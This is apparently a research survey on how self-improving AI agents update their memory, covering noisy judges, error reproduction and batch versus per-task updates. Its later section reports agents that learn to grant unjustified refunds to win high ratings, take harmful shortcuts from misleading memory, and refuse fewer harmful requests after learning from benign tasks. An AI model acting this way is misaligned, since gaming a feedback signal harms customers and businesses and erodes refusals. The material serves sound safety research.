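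Text is harder to average. Moving a tenth of the way from a 30-day refund limit to a 14-day one gives 28.4 days, which is useless as a refund rule. However, a system can give each lesson a score and adjust it gradually. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the system counts how often the agent used each lesson and how often success or failure followed. Lessons that repeatedly precede failures lose weight and become candidates for deletion. These counts are also noisy, because a failure counts against every lesson the agent retrieved for the task, including those that had nothing to do with the failure.

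### How many verdicts are enough?

Suppose a lesson is as likely to be right as wrong, and a judge assesses it correctly with probability $q$ in either case. By Bayes' rule, each independent favourable verdict multiplies the odds that the lesson is right by $q/(1-q)$. After $n$ favourable verdicts the odds are

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^n$$

If a judge is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 after one favourable verdict, 16 to 1 after two and 64 to 1 after three. An unfavourable verdict cancels a favourable one, so two favourable verdicts and one unfavourable verdict leave the odds at 4 to 1.

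The table also shows two more judges. One has the 72.7% accuracy that Ouyang and colleagues measured. The other is right 80% of the time but has a blind spot, the 10% of cases in which its verdict is always wrong, however many times the system asks. In the remaining cases, its verdicts are independent and wrong one time in nine.

| Agreeing verdicts | Right 80%, independent | Right 72.7%, independent | Right 80%, with a blind spot |
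|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 95% | 86% |

If the judge has a blind spot, the third verdict adds no information. If all its errors were shared across verdicts, confidence would stay at 80% no matter how many verdicts it gave. A batch job that asks the same model about 100 trajectories can average out the model's random errors, but will reproduce any mistake the model makes consistently.

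A temporary fault can cause the same error in several tasks. If the payments system has a two-hour outage, two refunds in a row may fail for the same reason, and an agent that updates after the second will treat it as confirmation of the first. A nightly update will also include the refunds that succeeded before and after the outage. When the update interval is much longer than the fault, the fault's effect is closer to independent noise than to a shared bias.

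Two checks can work about as well together as they would if their errors were independent. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a pair of checks on a fixed pool of candidate lessons, 80% of which were correct. The share of correct lessons was 90.0% among those that passed the first check, 91.7% among those that passed the second, and 96.5% among those that passed both. Given each check's error rate, independent errors would have produced 96.1%, so the two checks apparently shared few mistakes. However, requiring both checks also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

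Asadolahi and colleagues tried to correct an agent's inflated grades of its own work. More capable judges, judges from other model families and panels of judges all failed to do this reliably, because their errors correlated with the agent's. They argue that a useful signal must track the truth and have different errors from the agent's. Running the code or looking up a fact may provide such a signal.

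They then tested a correction method on BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent turns questions into database queries. The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memories, and 56.9% when the system lowered the scores of memories that another signal suggested were overrated. The biased self-grades still helped here, but they gave less than half the improvement that the corrected scores did.

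### Bad lessons from true outcomes

Even when the outcome of a task is known for certain, it may be due to luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how language models learn from one unlucky failure. Each of 256 invented scenarios had two interchangeable tools and a log of 180 to 365 runs showing that one was clearly more reliable. A scripted agent used the more reliable tool, which failed by chance. A model then used ReasoningBank's prompts to write a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model, which could see the log, the latest result and the lesson, chose a tool for the next run.

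Across 11 models, the agent in this session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was much larger when the log didn't include the fact that failures were independent. In that case switching tools isn't clearly a mistake, since a recent failure could mean that the tool is now faulty. But even when the log included that fact, the lesson raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points. Six models showed the effect. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the results ruled out an effect as large as 10 points.

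When the latest run had succeeded instead, the same lesson led the agent to choose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. So the lesson did nearly all its damage while the failure was still the latest result. A hot-path update takes effect at that point, while a batch update would usually arrive later. Nakayashiki didn't test batch updates, however. The tests also used single lessons in synthetic scenarios, so the harm may last longer in a real memory store.

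Better prompts reduced the problem without delaying updates. Prompting the lesson writer to judge the decision only on what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate of wrong choices to 7.5%. A single prompt for both successes and failures, which let the writer conclude that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

The lesson writer may also misunderstand what the agent can do. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) re-tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory on web tasks, giving both systems the true outcome of every task because model judges proved too noisy. On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points in the benchmark's usual task order. When the tasks were shuffled, the success rate fell by 4.5 points. Some stored lessons advised the agent to call APIs, although it could only use a browser. A lesson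 can therefore be much less likely to be right than the feedback behind it.

### Experiments with unreliable feedback

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much a judge's accuracy matters by simulating judges on the WebArena shopping tasks. They flipped a random share of the true outcomes to give accuracies from 50% (guessing) to 100%. ReasoningBank updated after every task as usual. Its success rates were similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest at 100%.

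This suggests that an agent can update after each task even with quite a poor judge. This may be because much of the advice in ReasoningBank is general, such as using a site's filters to narrow a search, and is sound even when the judge was wrong about the task it came from. The system also retrieves lessons from only one earlier task by default, which limits how many bad lessons can affect the agent at once.

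But the simulation covers only independent noise. With 20% of labels flipped at random, three similar failures would all be labeled successes less than 1% of the time, whereas a real judge that mistakes one kind of failure for success might mislabel all three. The test may also be too small to detect moderate harm. Even with true outcomes, Ye and colleagues' three runs of ReasoningBank on the shopping tasks differed by up to 3.2 points.

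Some systems are more sensitive than others to failures in their data. Ouyang and colleagues found that ReasoningBank's success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.5% to 49.7% when it learned from failures as well as successes. The same change lowered the success rate of Agent Workflow Memory, which normally learns only from successes, from 44.4% to 42.2%. A judge that marks many failures as successes is therefore a greater risk for a system like Agent Workflow Memory.

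*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) also tested random feedback errors, using questions about long conversations. Its memory system splits an entry only when the feedback passes a confidence threshold. Flipping 10% or 20% of the feedback made performance decline gradually, and at 10% the system still outperformed the strongest competing memory. The threshold works like a small batch because the system records each result immediately but reorganises the memory only after it has enough evidence.

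Ai and colleagues studied written criticism, which is closer to what a deployed agent gets from its users. They combined 11 datasets of writing, legal, academic and question-answering tasks, and put four-fifths of the sampled tasks in a training set. A small model, Qwen3-8B, attempted these tasks. In most datasets, a larger model that could see the reference answer or marking criteria played a user and criticised the answers. Each memory system then stored the conversations and attempted the remaining tasks. The table shows average scores, scaled so that the lowest score in each dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. "Simple search" retrieves whole past conversations that resemble the new question, and the last three rows are specialised memory systems.

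| System | Open-domain | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Simple search | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| A-Mem | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Mem0 | not tested | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| MemoryOS | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

None of the specialised systems beat simple search in any of these domains, and they mostly did worse than having no memory. The criticism was useful, since the model's score improved on most datasets when it retried the same question with the feedback in view, but the benefit was hard to carry over to other tasks. Scores also fluctuated as feedback accumulated, especially on legal and academic tasks, which Ai and colleagues take as evidence that the systems can't filter feedback well.

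Real users would probably be less helpful, since they rarely have the right answer. Human annotators slightly preferred the simulated criticism to criticism written by people, but they rated how natural and relevant it was, not whether it was correct. The experiment also didn't vary how noisy the feedback was or compare immediate with batch updates. It does suggest that keeping conversations as episodic records and searching them is a reasonable default until a system can write reliable lessons.

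### Weighing a wrong lesson against a late one

A break-even rule can combine the cost of delay with the risk of error. Let $p$ be the probability that a new lesson is right, $b$ its daily benefit if it is, $h$ the daily harm if it is wrong, and $D$ the number of days before someone or something removes a wrong lesson. Assume that the next batch job would accept the lesson if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. With an update interval of $T$ days, writing now brings a right lesson into use $T/2$ days earlier on average. If the lesson is wrong, writing now causes $D$ days of harm that waiting would have avoided. Writing now is better when

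$$p\,b\,\frac{T}{2} > (1-p)\,h\,D$$

Suppose the support agent is 80% sure of the 14-day limit. If it is right, the lesson prevents 20 wrong answers a day at £5 each, so $b$ is £100. If the limit is still 30 days, the agent will refuse perhaps five valid refunds a day, each costing the shop £20 in lost custom, so $h$ is also £100. With a nightly batch, writing now has an expected gain of £40. The expected loss is £20 for each day a wrong lesson stays, so the agent should write now if a wrong lesson would be removed in less than two days. If it would stay for a week, the expected loss is £140 and the agent should wait.

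For a given $p$, removing bad lessons faster therefore makes immediate writing safer. If the nightly job also rechecks stored lessons and removes the bad ones, $D$ is $T/2$ as well, and the rule reduces to $pb > (1-p)h$. If $b = h$ too, the agent should write any lesson that is more likely right than wrong, whatever the update interval.

This comparison also assumes that the batch job rejects every wrong lesson. If it catches only a fraction $c$ of them, waiting avoids only that fraction of the harm, and the right side becomes $c(1-p)hD$. A batch job that misses the same errors as the agent may have a $c$ near zero, in which case waiting only delays the good lessons.

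The sizes of $b$ and $h$ vary by task. In 150 test cases, *StateWise* (2026) compared agents that had a correct memory record, a corrupted one or none. They completed 80.7% of tasks with the correct record, 45.3% with none and only slightly fewer with the corrupted one. By that measure, $b$ is much larger than $h$, which favours writing early. However, the record held information that the agents needed, so they were bound to fail more often without it. The corrupted records also led to unsafe actions, and one of those may do far more harm than a failed task.

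The agent can also wait for more evidence without waiting for the nightly batch. Suppose it waits for the next two refund tasks, about two and a half hours later, and writes the 14-day lesson only if both support it. If all three verdicts are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the agent has a 51% chance of writing a correct lesson and less than a 1% chance of writing a wrong one. Even if wrong lessons last a week, this policy is worth about £15 more to the shop than waiting for the nightly job, while writing after the first rejection is worth £100 less than waiting. But if an outage lasts through all three tasks, the agent will still store a false rule.

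## How can one stored error reinforce itself?

Suppose an outage makes three debit-card refunds fail, and the support agent stores the lesson "Refunds to debit cards fail, so offer store credit instead." The payments system recovers an hour later, but the lesson stays in memory. When the next customer asks for a refund to a debit card, the agent retrieves the lesson and offers store credit. The customer accepts, and the software logs a success. That night a batch job reads the day's trajectories, finds several debit-card customers who accepted store credit, and writes the new lesson "Store credit resolves debit-card complaints." Memory now holds two entries that lead the agent to make the same mistake.

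The error lasts because the agent has stopped trying debit-card refunds, so it never sees one succeed. Some other errors lead to failures that the agent can see. For example, if the agent wrongly believed that the refund limit was 60 days, it would keep submitting late refunds and the payments system would keep rejecting them.

The example involves both error propagation and error reproduction. In error propagation, the agent retrieves a stored error in later tasks and acts on it, as when it offers store credit to each new debit-card customer. In error reproduction, the stored error shapes the agent's later trajectories, and a model draws the same error from them as a new lesson. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) introduced the term "error reproduction".

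Deleting the first lesson stops its direct harm but leaves the second lesson in place. Even if staff delete both, the log still contains the trajectories in which the agent offered store credit, and the next batch job may draw the same lesson from them. To end the loop, staff would have to delete the first lesson and every lesson derived from it, and mark the affected trajectories so that the job ignores them. They can find these lessons and trajectories only if the software records which lessons were in the agent's prompt during each task and which trajectories the model read when it wrote each lesson.

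Staff should also write down the correct rule, since agents in *StateWise* did far worse with no record than with a correct one. If the store held both that rule and the reason for the earlier failures, the model that writes lessons could interpret the old trajectories properly.

An error can survive even if it never influences a task. *KEEPER* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly rewrite their memory, and uses the term "self-consistency bias" for incorrect claims that persist from one version to the next. It counts these separately from claims that come back after a correction. A deleted lesson that returns from the log would resemble a claim that comes back.

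### How closely agents copy their records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied error propagation in three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and the third classifies network traffic by type of attack. Each agent stores past tasks with its own outputs and, for a new task, retrieves the most similar ones as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

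Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records to an agent's memory. The agents started with 100 to 180 records and worked through between 1,200 and 2,400 tasks. The first rule adds nothing, and the second adds every task. The third, a lenient filter, adds a task if a language model approves the output. The fourth, a strict filter, compares the output with the right answer, as a stand-in for careful human review. The table shows success rates.

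| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Lenient filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding everything was worse than learning nothing, though the difference was clear only for the first two agents. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to experience-following, their term for an agent's tendency to produce output that closely resembles a stored output when the new task closely resembles the stored one. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and the add-everything rule stores the repeated mistake as another example.

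For the driving agent, the two filters produced memories of almost the same size (1,161 and 1,178 records), so the number of records can't explain the 14-point difference in success. The health-records agent tolerated errors better. Its lenient filter added nearly 1,800 records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so well over half of the new records must have been wrong. Success was still almost twice as high as with the starting records alone. A flawed query may still show the agent how a database is laid out, which would make it more useful than a flawed driving path.

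To measure the damage from errors, Xiong and colleagues ran an error-free version of each rule for the driving agent. It retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored output with the true path. At first, every ordinary version did worse than its error-free counterpart. With the add-everything rule and the lenient filter, the gap widened during the run, as expected if errors were building up. With the strict filter, the gap narrowed, and the agent slightly overtook its error-free counterpart at the very end of the 2,000-task test, so the lead may not last.

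A strict filter starts slowly because it rejects about half of the driving agent's early work, but the records it keeps are better examples for later tasks. It also doesn't need to delay the update much if the right answer is available when the task ends. For a support agent, the equivalent check might take days.

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records. One rule periodically removes records that the agent has rarely or never retrieved during the latest period. It shrank the memories by at least 60% and lowered success by less than two percentage points. A second rule removes a record once the agent has retrieved it at least five times with poor average results. With the strict check, the second rule raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% for health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network traffic. With the lenient judge, it lowered success on network traffic from 60.7%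 to 53.1%, because the judge's mistakes caused good records to be deleted as well as bad ones to be stored.

These memories hold episodic records and no inferred lessons. Keeping only raw records therefore doesn't protect an agent from its earlier mistakes.

More recent models also copy what they find in memory. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six of them on tasks where the agent's earlier experience was out of date. When agents had done the earlier task themselves, they checked the stored result after their first write in 30% of runs and succeeded in 46%. When the researchers instead gave them a hand-written record that included such a check, they checked in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. With the check removed from that record, they checked in 17% of runs and succeeded in 58%. Agents evidently copy good habits as well as bad ones, so a support agent whose records ended with a check that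 the refund had arrived might be more likely to make that check itself.

### A memory that keeps no lessons

Wang and colleagues asked whether an agent should keep lessons at all. They compared four designs. The first stores trajectories, the second stores lessons and the third stores both. The fourth, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories, uses them to write guidance for each task, and then discards the guidance.

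Anti-Persistence has four ways of using past trajectories. It can put them straight into the prompt, extract action patterns from successes, write a higher-level plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. To choose between these, it looks up the 10 most similar tasks in a log of past choices and outcomes, and gives each option $\mu$ the score

$$\hat{r}_\mu + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{n_\mu}}$$

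Here $\hat{r}_\mu$ is the option's average reward on those tasks, with more weight on similar and recent ones, and $n_\mu$ is the number of times the agent used it. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the option required an extra model call. The square-root term favors rarely used options, adding 0.54 for an option used twice and 0.38 for one used four times. The agent picks the option with the highest score, except early on and in a tenth of later choices, when it picks by other means to make sure it tries them all. It then retrieves up to five suitable trajectories (plus one success for contrast when it writes warnings) and starts the task. Afterwards it stores the new trajectory and the outcome.

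In this design, the agent records evidence immediately but draws inferences from it only when a task requires them. New evidence is available for the next task, as with a hot-path update, but the agent doesn't keep the inferred lessons in memory for later tasks.

The experiment used three benchmarks: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop (a simulated online shop). In each of 10 rounds, the agent did 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then did separate test tasks with the memory frozen. Wang and colleagues repeated this with three models and three random seeds. The table compares average success after the last round with that of an agent without memory.

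| Model | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5% | 59.6% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 53.4% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

On average, stored lessons were better than no memory but worse than the trajectories they came from. Adding lessons to trajectories hurt Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models, the most. With Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest, keeping both was better than keeping trajectories alone and almost as good as Anti-Persistence. A more capable model may write better lessons or be better at ignoring bad ones. The case against storing lessons could therefore be weaker for today's frontier models, which the experiment didn't include.

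Anti-Persistence also used the fewest model calls, at 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for trajectories or for both together. But an agent can also make fewer calls because it quit before finishing the task. With both kinds of memory, Llama-4-Scout made only 1.2 calls per ScienceWorld task and succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.3 calls and 20.0% with trajectories alone. Wang and colleagues note that this pattern is consistent with agents stopping too early, but they don't establish the cause. So some of the damage may have little to do with false lessons.

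Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in what it keeps and in how it selects and uses trajectories. A further experiment isolated the effect of keeping guidance by comparing two versions that both wrote guidance for the current task. One version then discarded the guidance, while the other stored it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
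| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that storing such guidance did harm in these settings, but weaker evidence that agents reproduced stored errors, because guidance that is right for one task can be wrong for the next. For example, "Go straight to the microwave" is good advice for heating an egg but bad advice for finding a mug. Stored guidance also takes up prompt space that could have held trajectories.

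Checking lessons before storing them had mixed results. On WebShop with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a filter based on GPT-5.5 raised the success rate of the lessons-only design from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They don't report the uncertainty of these figures.

Good lessons can still be worth keeping. In another of their tests, on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Correct lessons helped much more than incorrect ones hurt, at least over a single task. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) found lasting benefits. Its agent stores a lesson after repairing a mistake. Of these repairs, 76.9% still worked the second time the agent met the task and 67.3%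 the third time, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for an agent that simply retried. This is a much easier test than applying lessons to new tasks, because the lessons come from repairs that worked and the agent meets the same task again.

### Do wrong lessons produce more wrong lessons?

Wang and colleagues checked their logs for errors passed from older lessons to newer ones. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where the agent retrieved it than on tasks where it didn't. They then traced each lesson to the trajectories it came from, and identified its ancestors, the older lessons that the agent had read during those tasks. In most of six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons with at least one flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on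 ALFWorld.

The link is only an association. If an agent retrieves certain lessons mainly for difficult tasks, those lessons will get flags even if they are sound, and new lessons from the same tasks will probably get flags too, without inheriting any error. Wang and colleagues also say that they didn't verify the totals against the underlying logs, and they don't report how many lessons were in each group. A direct test would plant a false lesson in one of two otherwise identical memories, delete it after a few rounds, and count how often the same falsehood appeared in each afterward.

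A faulty lesson can reproduce in three steps. The model reads a trajectory that the lesson influenced, it writes another faulty lesson, and the system admits the new lesson to memory. If these steps have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, each given that the earlier steps occurred, the lesson reproduces in 10% of cases. Preventing any one step prevents reproduction by this route. Anti-Persistence prevents the third because it never admits a lesson.

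But trajectories still carry errors from one task to the next. If the support agent's temporary guidance is to offer store credit, the trajectory will show that it did so, and the agent may retrieve that trajectory during the next task and receive the same guidance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, but their experiments don't measure how often it does.

They also tested AutoRefine, a system that scores its lessons by the success of the tasks that used them. Every two rounds, it deletes the lowest-scoring fifth, except for lessons it has rarely retrieved. Its average success across the nine combinations was 46.7%, slightly below the 49.0% for a memory that simply stores lessons. The comparison shows that regular deletion doesn't guarantee a better memory, but it doesn't show that deletion failed, because AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently.

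### When would errors multiply?

A simple branching model can show when the loop would get out of hand. The model is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose a faulty lesson influences $m$ tasks before its removal, and each of those tasks leads to a new faulty lesson with probability $q$. Each faulty lesson then produces $mq$ new ones on average, and after $g$ generations the expected number of new faulty lessons is

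$$(mq)^g$$

If $mq$ is below 1, the errors eventually die out, and the expected total number of errors, including the first, is $1/(1-mq)$. If $mq$ is above 1, their number grows on average.

Suppose all 20 of the shop's daily refund tasks read a faulty lesson, and staff remove it after a day, so $m = 20$. If $q = 4\%$, $mq$ is 0.8 and the expected total is five faulty lessons. If $q = 6\%$, $mq$ is 1.2 and the tenth generation contains about six faulty lessons on average. Even at 6%, if tasks are independent, the errors have about a two-thirds chance of dying out by luck. A team could therefore see several errors disappear and wrongly conclude that its memory corrects itself.

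Removing faulty lessons sooner reduces $m$. With $q = 6\%$, the shop keeps $mq$ below 1 if it removes each one within 16 refund tasks, or about 19 hours. A deletion rule that waits for five uses, like the one Xiong and colleagues tested, can keep errors from multiplying only if $q$ is below 20%.

The update interval determines how quickly one generation follows another. If the support agent updates its memory after each task, the next refund task can read a faulty lesson and produce another one. With a refund task every 72 minutes, an error could pass through up to 20 generations a day. With a nightly batch, every task that starts during the day reads the memory released the night before. The batch job may infer several faulty lessons from the day's trajectories, but no task can read them until the job finishes. This limits the loop to one generation per batch and gives staff a chance to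 intervene between generations. A system that infers lessons immediately but releases them only at night has the same protection.

Delay alone doesn't reduce $mq$, however, and a long interval between batches can increase it. If only the batch job removes faulty lessons, each one influences 20 refund tasks with a nightly job and 140 with a weekly one. With $q = 1\%$, $mq$ is 0.2 for the nightly job and 1.4 for the weekly job. The errors therefore die out with the nightly job. The weekly job allows fewer generations of errors, but each is larger than the last.

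A batch job can lower $q$ by merging duplicates, so that 20 trajectories with the same mistake lead to one new lesson instead of 20. But it may also count them as 20 independent confirmations, even though the agent made the same choice each time because of one old lesson. The job can avoid this error if its input includes which lessons the agent had read.

The branching model exaggerates the harm from exact duplicates, because the shop has only 20 refund tasks a day and 10 copies of a lesson can't mislead more than 20 customers in that time. Duplicates are still a problem because staff have to find them all, and because the copies can crowd the correct rule out of search results. The experiments so far don't provide an estimate of $mq$ for a deployed agent. Wang and colleagues warn that their measure of reproduction, the chance that a lesson with a flagged ancestor is itself flagged, doesn't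 count how many new faulty lessons each faulty one produces.

### When feedback rewards bad conduct

Trying a debit-card refund would expose the store-credit error. The loop is harder to break when the feedback consistently rewards bad conduct. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which the agent stored its actions and the feedback they received. Every 10 rounds, they tested its conduct on 10 requests. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

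Customers probably do give higher ratings when they get refunds, so each new refund adds accurate evidence for this harmful lesson. A batch job that averaged the ratings of 1,000 conversations would support the lesson more strongly than a single conversation would. A gate that approved any memory change for raising ratings would accept the lesson too. Waiting helps only if someone measures what the shop wants, such as the share of refunds that were justified.

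Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. In one case, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful option in more than 60% of cases, but never took it without the memory. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the test measures how susceptible the models were, not how often such histories arise in practice. Instructing the models to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

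Memory can also worsen an agent's conduct even when every stored lesson is correct. In another of their experiments, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it drew strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, and 54.4% afterwards. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with seven models that learned only from harmless tasks. It used Agent Workflow Memory to build a memory offline and freeze it, and ReasoningBank to update a memory online as the agent worked. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that five of the models carried out.

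| Model | No memory | Offline memory | Online memory | Longer prompt, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 79% | 68% |

Offline and online memory did similar damage, even though the offline memory was frozen and couldn't be updated with results it had influenced. The two systems write different kinds of lessons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but it suggests that postponing updates wouldn't prevent the problem. In the last column, extra instructions took up as much of the prompt as the memories had. These instructions had little effect, so the damage came from the content of the memories, not the added length.

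This likely happened because lessons from ordinary tasks explain how to get things done but not when to refuse. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe. However, some of the increase in unsafe behavior came from greater competence. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, 39% of the newly unsafe cases arose mainly because memory helped the agent format its actions correctly. Adding records of refusals to memory reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer legitimate tasks.

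*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of an agent storing its own answers with and without biased feedback. Agents started with memories that mixed correct and misleading entries, then answered three related questions, storing each answer before the next question. In one condition, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. Without this biased feedback, Qwen3-235B's share of unsafe answers was 77% in both the first and third rounds; with it, the share rose from 77% to 83%. On tasks that involved tools, the share rose from 77% to 83% without the biased feedback and from 75% to 90% with it. Storing its own flawed work was therefore enough to make this agent give more unsafe answers on tool tasks, and biased feedback increased the effect. A hostile user could start the same loop by planting misleading experience in memory.

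A tool that let agents correct their memories helped much more with questions than with tool tasks. On questions, in the third round with biased feedback, a prompt about safety lowered Qwen3-235B's share of unsafe answers from 83% to 54%, and adding the correction tool lowered it to 27%. On tool tasks, the prompt lowered it from 90% to 86%, and adding the correction tool lowered it only to 82%. A misleading workflow may be harder to recognise than a misleading fact because each of its steps can look like normal work.

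## Does rewriting memory after every task damage it?

Memory can also get worse when every trajectory behind it is correct. Suppose the support agent has stored the lesson "Refunds: 14 days for damaged goods, 30 days for everything else." After a task about a broken lamp, a model changes the entry to "Check that the customer is within the 14-day refund limit." The new entry is correct for the lamp, but the agent will wrongly refuse the next customer who returns an unwanted coat after 20 days. Rewriting memory after each of the day's 200 tasks gives the model 200 chances to lose a detail like this, while rewriting it in one nightly batch gives it only one.

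*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, released in May 2026 and later revised, measures how much harm such rewriting does. The researchers kept the evidence the same and varied how often a model turned it into lessons. *Auto-Dreamer* also tests different update intervals.

### Puzzles with known answers

ARC-AGI is a benchmark of puzzles that show pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For a version called ARC-AGI Stream, the researchers generated puzzles by combining one of six ways to select objects (such as the largest object, or those inside a frame) with one of seven ways to change them (such as recolouring or mirroring). The model answers with a Python program. Because the researchers know the rule behind every puzzle, they can tell when a lesson has mixed up two kinds of puzzle.

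In the one-pass condition, the model reads the whole pool of solved puzzles and writes its lessons in a single update. In the streamed condition, the model receives puzzles singly or in small batches and updates its memory after each batch. Streamed updates can be forced or optional. In forced mode, the model must turn every batch into lessons and doesn't keep the solved puzzles in memory. In optional mode, it can keep a solved puzzle as an episodic record, delete an entry or write a lesson.

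The main tests supplied correct solutions, so a bad memory can't be the result of misleading evidence, like the customers who accepted store credit. The whole memory goes into the prompt at test time, so a failed search can't explain poor results either.

### The 19 problems

In the best-known result, researchers took 19 problems that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had the model build a memory from those problems and their correct solutions. They then asked it to solve the problems again. With a memory built in one pass, it still solved 18 or 19 of them (the paper gives both figures). With a memory built by streaming through the problems ten times, it solved 10 (52.6%).

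According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of these problems, but in the body its accuracy falls to about 54%, which means it failed on about 46%. The count of 10 out of 19 is consistent with the figure in the body.

In one of the paper's case studies, the memory held a single entry after ten passes through 19 problems, or 190 updates. The entry was an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 on a new puzzle that only required erasing all objects of one colour. Without memory, the model wrote a program that was right on all 10 test grids, but with the entry in its prompt, it looked for a frame and got all 10 wrong.

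Over ten repeats of the 19-problem experiment, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass memory and 55.8% with streamed memory, with standard deviations of 7.8 and 7.1 points. The 14-point gap is too large to be chance, so the schedule mattered, but one-pass memory no longer came close to 100%.

A likely reason is that the researchers picked the 19 problems because the model had solved them, and it may have solved some by luck. A larger test supports this. Across all 33 problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time in ten runs without memory, its average accuracy was 58.5%. If it could reliably solve the original 19, that average would have been at least 79%. By the same arithmetic, its accuracy on the 19 without memory can't have been much above 65%, assuming both tests scored problems the same way. If so, one-pass memory did no harm on average, and streamed memory lowered accuracy by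 about nine points at most, rather than the 45 or so implied by the headline result.

The 33-problem test has its own evidence of damage.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Streamed, one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Streamed, ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

After one round, average accuracy had barely changed, but the model failed all ten attempts on 11 of the 33 problems. If it normally solved a problem half the time, the chance of ten straight failures would be only about one in a thousand. It solved the other 22 problems about 83% of the time, so memory had made the agent more reliable on some problems and caused it to fail every attempt on others. A team that tracked only the average would miss this. After ten rounds, the average had fallen too.

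### Larger batches helped, with exceptions

In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 built a memory from up to 400 solved puzzles and then attempted 50 new ones of the same six kinds. Using all 400 puzzles takes 400 updates with one puzzle per update, 50 with batches of 8, and 12 or 13 with batches of 32. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Puzzles per update | Mode | After 100 puzzles | After 200 | After 400 |
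|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forced | 51.8% ± 3.0 | 41.0% ± 4.7 | 43.2% ± 6.8 |
| 8 | Forced | 38.4% ± 6.0 | 52.6% ± 3.7 | 47.8% ± 4.2 |
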